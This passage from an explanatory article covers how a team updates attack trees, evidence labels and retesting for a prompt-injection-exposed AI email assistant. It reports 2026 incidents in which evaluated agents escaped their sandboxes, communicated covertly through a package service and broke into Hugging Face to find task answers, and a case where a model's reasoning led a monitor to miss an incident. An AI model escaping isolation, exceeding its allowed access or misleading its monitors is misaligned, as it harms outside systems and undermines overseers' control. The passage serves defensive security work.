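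Pinning also creates ongoing work, because every legitimate update to a description changes the hash and means the tool must be approved again. If the approver sees only that something changed, they will soon approve updates without reading them, so the screen should show the old and new descriptions side by side.

The crosswalk can also mislead in the other direction, when a requirement seems to cover a node but doesn't. It maps the node where a developer installs a malicious server to requirement E006, which concerns due diligence on AI model suppliers. E006 doesn't require a company to vet whoever wrote a small tool for looking up software packages. Schneider is willing to stretch the requirement that far, but says the node then needs a sentence justifying it. Without that sentence, an auditor could correctly find that the company meets E006 even though nobody has checked who wrote its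 tools.

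## When and how the tree is revised

A test result can change the value of an existing node, as when the tool restriction's bypass rate goes from an estimated 2% to a measured 100%. The team then recalculates the root's value. A result can also show that the tree has the wrong nodes. If a tester gets the attachments out through an image address and the tree lists outgoing mail as the only way out, the team must add a node for the image address, find every path that the node creates, and reselect which tests to run.

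A fix can also change the tree's structure, because any component it adds can itself be attacked. For example, blocking outside email during summaries requires code that decides whether the current task is a summary. An attacker who makes that code decide wrongly can use the email tool again, so the decision needs its own node.

New capabilities have larger effects on the tree. If an assistant gains memory, the tree needs paths like the earlier one from Monday's email to Thursday's theft. If the assistant starts working with a second agent, each agent's output becomes a possible entry point for attacks on the other. Schneider points out that one compromised agent can contaminate others through their normal messages.

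### Evidence labels

Schneider uses five labels for the evidence behind a control. He sets no expiry dates for them and doesn't spell out what each one entitles a team to claim, so the last two columns of this table are suggestions:

| Label | What it means | What it justifies | When it should lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Nobody has tested the control | Using a guess to rank tests | When someone reviews or tests the control |
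| Design-reviewed | Someone has analysed the architecture only | Believing the control could work if built as described | When the design changes |
| Lab-validated | The control passed a node test | Using the measured rate for that node | When the control, its model or its settings change |
| End-to-end validated | A path test confirmed the control | Claiming that it works in the assembled system, on that path | When anything on the path changes |
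| Regression-tested | The control passed on several versions of the system | Expecting it to survive similar changes | At each new version, until the tests pass again |

A team should record each kind of evidence separately, because a control can earn a higher label without earning the ones below it. For example, it can pass the same node test on five versions without ever undergoing a path test. A team that keeps only the "highest" label would lose that information.

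"Passed" also poorly describes a control that fails at some rate. A goal-lock that misses 15% of hijacked plans fails the assertion that it stops 95% of them, but the measured rate is still the best available value for the node. The label should include the rate, the number of attempts, the date and the version tested.

Labels should also expire over time, because attackers improve even when the system doesn't change. One possible interval is a quarter, which AIUC-1 uses for its retests. Anthropic did something similar with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. In April 2026 it froze changes to them for about a month and required every environment it had fixed to be recertified before further use. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company found problems in over 10% of the environments it had been using.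 These were flaws in training tasks rather than failed security controls, but they had built up despite automated and human review.

### An isolation assumption that failed

AI companies measure how well their models can hack by having them attack practice targets inside a sandbox. This is safe only if the models can't reach outside systems. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got out through a shared service for installing software packages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks, and no outsider had hijacked them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about.

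Earlier, in late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through the package service and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led responders to one of the evaluations, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

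In an attack tree, "reach the internet through the package service" would be an OR node, and each flaw in the service would be a child. The repairs in early July fixed the known flaws. The observation from May was a reason to treat the whole service as a way out and look for other flaws, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. This is an interpretation, as neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's August post mentions attack trees.

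Anthropic's isolation failed more simply, because an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake. The models' instructions said it had none, and the models attacked real systems. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Its subsequent assessment reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

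The dates of OpenAI's training pauses come from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | The evaluation involved; all work with the internal model mainly responsible; reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned training run until 28 August | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models; internal ones briefly; higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
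| Changed | Removed the package service from the affected environment; began adding stronger sandboxes and separate layers of network control; extended monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run; moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation; asked evaluators to verify the sandbox before every evaluation |
| Resumed | Work that met the new requirements, one workload at a time; some smaller training runs were still on hold on 1 September | Cyber evaluations and most training; some high-risk environments were still on hold on 31 August |

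Some of the new controls can fail in new ways. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. In a tree, a monitor that reads reasoning after a run needs a node below it for the case where the model's reasoning misleads it into not raising an alarm.

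### Triggers for retesting

Schneider recommends retesting high-impact nodes after model updates, the addition of new tools and changes to prompt templates. New attack techniques and incidents should also lead to retesting, since they can make a value wrong even when the system hasn't changed.

A model update can change a rate substantially. In a simulation based on the evaluation incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a test OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to its own incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Both companies' newer models did better, but the team can't assume its next update will also be an improvement.

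The update affects only some nodes. A result for the allow-list remains valid if the code and the list haven't changed. The goal-lock needs a new test if its classifier uses the new model. It probably also needs one if only the assistant uses the new model, because a different model may write hijacked plans differently.

Before connecting a new tool to an agent, the team should add nodes for everything the tool makes possible, including uses its designers didn't intend. For example, OpenAI supplied the package service so that agents could install software, but agents could also use it to pass messages and fetch outside pages.

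Prompts are easy to change and can matter just as much. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A team that shortens such instructions to save money may be removing a control without noticing. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. A model that finds such a claim false may then be less likely to treat anything in its environment as real.

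When a new attack technique appears, the team first searches the tree for nodes where it could work. The team then adds the technique to the attack samples for those nodes and retests the ones whose results could change a decision. If the technique fits no node, the tree may be missing a branch.

Incidents at other companies are also triggers for revising the tree. According to a letter to Anthropic on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest of the incidents then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident took about seven months to surface. An outside event can prompt a useful search, but a company that waits for one may leave its own incidents undiscovered for a long time.

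### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of saved tests that a team reruns after each change to check that what used to work still does. For the email assistant, it would contain malicious emails, hijacked plans and ordinary tasks, each with the correct result. Promptfoo can run such a suite on a schedule and at each release, though Schneider notes that a team has to build its own chart of bypass rates over time.

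The suite is good at catching old mistakes that return, such as an allow-list entry that someone restores by accident, but it only repeats known attacks. If developers adjust the goal-lock until it stops every saved plan, the suite will report no bypasses, even though a new way of presenting the theft may work as well as before.

A suite made only of past successes can also show false progress. In the earlier invented test, 45 of 300 hijacked plans got past the goal-lock. Suppose the goal-lock's answers vary from run to run, and plans of the same kind are equally hard to catch. If the team changed nothing and ran those 45 plans again, only about 13 would get through, because many succeeded by luck the first time. The team might credit a worthless fix with a 70% improvement. To avoid this, it should rerun each saved attack several times before the fix and compare those results with runs after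 it, or measure the fix on new attacks.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods and also ran a new wave of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Tests built from incidents also need to be supplemented with new attacks. Anthropic says that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" its four incidents and that, although the tests now cover those incidents, other gaps are likely.

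The same caution applies to monitors that a company checks against a past incident. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising that behaviour, so a different kind of incident would be a harder test.

### Updating a bypass rate after a model change

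After a model update, the old results are weaker evidence but still useful. The team can keep part of them by using a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible bypass rate is. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). Each bypass adds one to a, and each blocked attempt adds one to b.

Suppose the team starts with Beta(1, 9) for the goal-lock. This is a guess of 10%, with as much weight as ten attempts. The team then runs 100 attempts and sees 15 bypasses:

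Beta(1 + 15, 9 + 85) = Beta(16, 94), with a mean of 16/110, or 14.5%

The 95% interval is 8.6% to 21.7%. Now the goal-lock's model changes. The team decides to count each old attempt as one fifth of an attempt, so the 15 bypasses become 3 and the 85 blocks become 17:

Beta(1 + 3, 9 + 17) = Beta(4, 26), with a mean of 4/30, or 13.3%

The interval widens to between 3.9% and 27.4%. The mean falls slightly only because the original guess of 10% now has more weight, so the drop is not evidence that the new model is safer.

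The one-fifth discount is a judgement. A team whose results had barely moved through several updates could justify a smaller discount, and the large differences between models in the previous examples are a reason for a bigger one. The choice has a visible effect even after a new test. Here is what would happen if the new model let through 30 of another 100 attempts:

| Weight of the old attempts | Mean before the new test | Mean after it |
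|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| One fifth | 13.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 10.0% | 28.2% |

Counting the old results at full weight hides much of the deterioration. Discounting them makes the team less certain but doesn't show whether the new model is better or worse, so the team should use the discounted rate only until it has new results. If the old and new results differ sharply, it makes sense to drop the old ones.

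### Three versions of the email assistant's tree

The following trees use these rates for the goal-lock and invented values for everything else. Each percentage is the attacker's chance of getting past that step. "In order" marks an ordered AND. "Lab-validated" means the rate comes from a node test.

**2 March 2026: before any tests**

```
Steal the attachments (in order)                  0.03%
├─ Email gets past content scanning         90%   assumed
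├─ Trust filter lets the text through       50%   assumed
├─ Goal-lock misses the hijacked plan       10%   assumed
├─ Tool restriction allows file access       2%   assumed
└─ Allow-list and approval let mail out     30%   assumed
```

The company allows at most 1%, so the assistant looks safe to release. The team then tests the goal-lock and the tool restriction, reviews the design of the trust filter, and asks a tester who hasn't seen the tree to steal a marker file.

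**30 March 2026: after the first round**

```
Steal the attachments (in order)                  6.5%
├─ Email gets past content scanning         90%   assumed
├─ Trust filter lets the text through       50%   design-reviewed
├─ Goal-lock misses the hijacked plan     14.5%   lab-validated
├─ Tool restriction allows file access     100%   failed
└─ Files leave the company (OR)            100%
   ├─ Allow-list and approval let mail out  30%   assumed
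   └─ Answer displays an outside image     100%   no control
```

In the revised tree, the goal-lock and the tool restriction have new values. The image path changes the tree's structure, and the controls on outgoing mail are irrelevant until someone closes that path. The company postpones the release, blocks outside email during summaries, and filters outside images from all answers. By June, the goal-lock uses a new model and the assistant has memory.

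**15 June 2026: after the fixes, the new model and memory**

```
Steal the attachments (OR)                               0.28%
├─ Within one summary (in order)                         0.10%
│  ├─ Email gets past content scanning             90%   assumed
│  ├─ Trust filter lets the text through           50%   design-reviewed
│  ├─ Goal-lock misses the hijacked plan         13.3%   lapsed
│  ├─ Assistant opens the file store              100%   failed
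│  └─ Files leave the company (OR)                1.6%
│     ├─ By email (in order)                      0.6%
│     │  ├─ Code mistakes the summary for a reply   2%   assumed
│     │  └─ Allow-list and approval let mail out   30%   assumed
│     └─ Image filter misses the address            1%   design-reviewed
└─ Through memory, over two sessions (in order)          0.18%
   ├─ Email gets past scanning and trust filter    45%   as above
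   ├─ Assistant saves the instructions             20%   assumed
   ├─ A later reply session retrieves them         50%   assumed
   ├─ Goal-lock misses the hijacked plan         13.3%   lapsed
   ├─ Assistant opens the file store              100%   failed
   └─ Allow-list and approval let mail out         30%   assumed
```

The root is below the limit again, but nearly two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the memory path, and nobody has tested either of its new steps. If the assistant saved every malicious instruction that reached it, the root would rise to 0.99%. If the goal-lock's rate were 27%, near the top of its interval, the root would be 0.56%. If both were true, it would be 2.0%. The team should test what the assistant writes to memory and retest the goal-lock before letting anyone use the new version.

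Keeping old versions of the tree lets the team look up what it believed when an incident occurred and whether that belief came from a test or a guess. If the team overwrote the tree instead, it would lose the record that the tool restriction's 2% never had any evidence behind it.

### When to stop a round

A team can stop a round once no remaining test could plausibly change its decision. When testing a single control, the team should choose the number of attempts beforehand. If testers check the result repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks convincing, they will be wrong more often than their confidence level suggests. With five evenly spaced checks, a 5% chance of a false alarm becomes about 14%. Testers who want to stop early can use a stricter threshold at each check.

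Deciding when to stop looking for missing routes is harder. An estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives some guidance. The chance that the next successful attack uses a new route is roughly the number of routes seen exactly once divided by the number of successful attacks. If 60 successful attacks used eight routes, and three of those routes appeared only once, this chance is about 3/60, or 5%. The estimate assumes that the next attacker works like the testers, so it can be much too low for someone with better tools.

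It is safer to end a round and restart evaluations only after testers have attacked the repaired system and been free to look for other routes. Repairing the last known route isn't enough. OpenAI did that in early July, and the isolation failed again a day after evaluations resumed. Anthropic now asks evaluators to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally at length before any evaluation begins.

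The team also needs a rule for interrupting a test that goes wrong. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in June the evaluation kept running after staff had linked it to the alert. One drawback is that the monitoring behind these alerts uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, by OpenAI's estimate.

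Schneider gives no figures on whether teams that repeat the cycle have fewer incidents or miss fewer attacks. A team can collect some evidence by recording, for each new successful attack, whether the path was already in the tree and what labels its controls had. If most successful attacks get past controls labelled lab-validated, the node tests are too easy or the labels last too long. If most use paths missing from the tree, the team should spend less of the next round on node tests and more on searching for missing paths.
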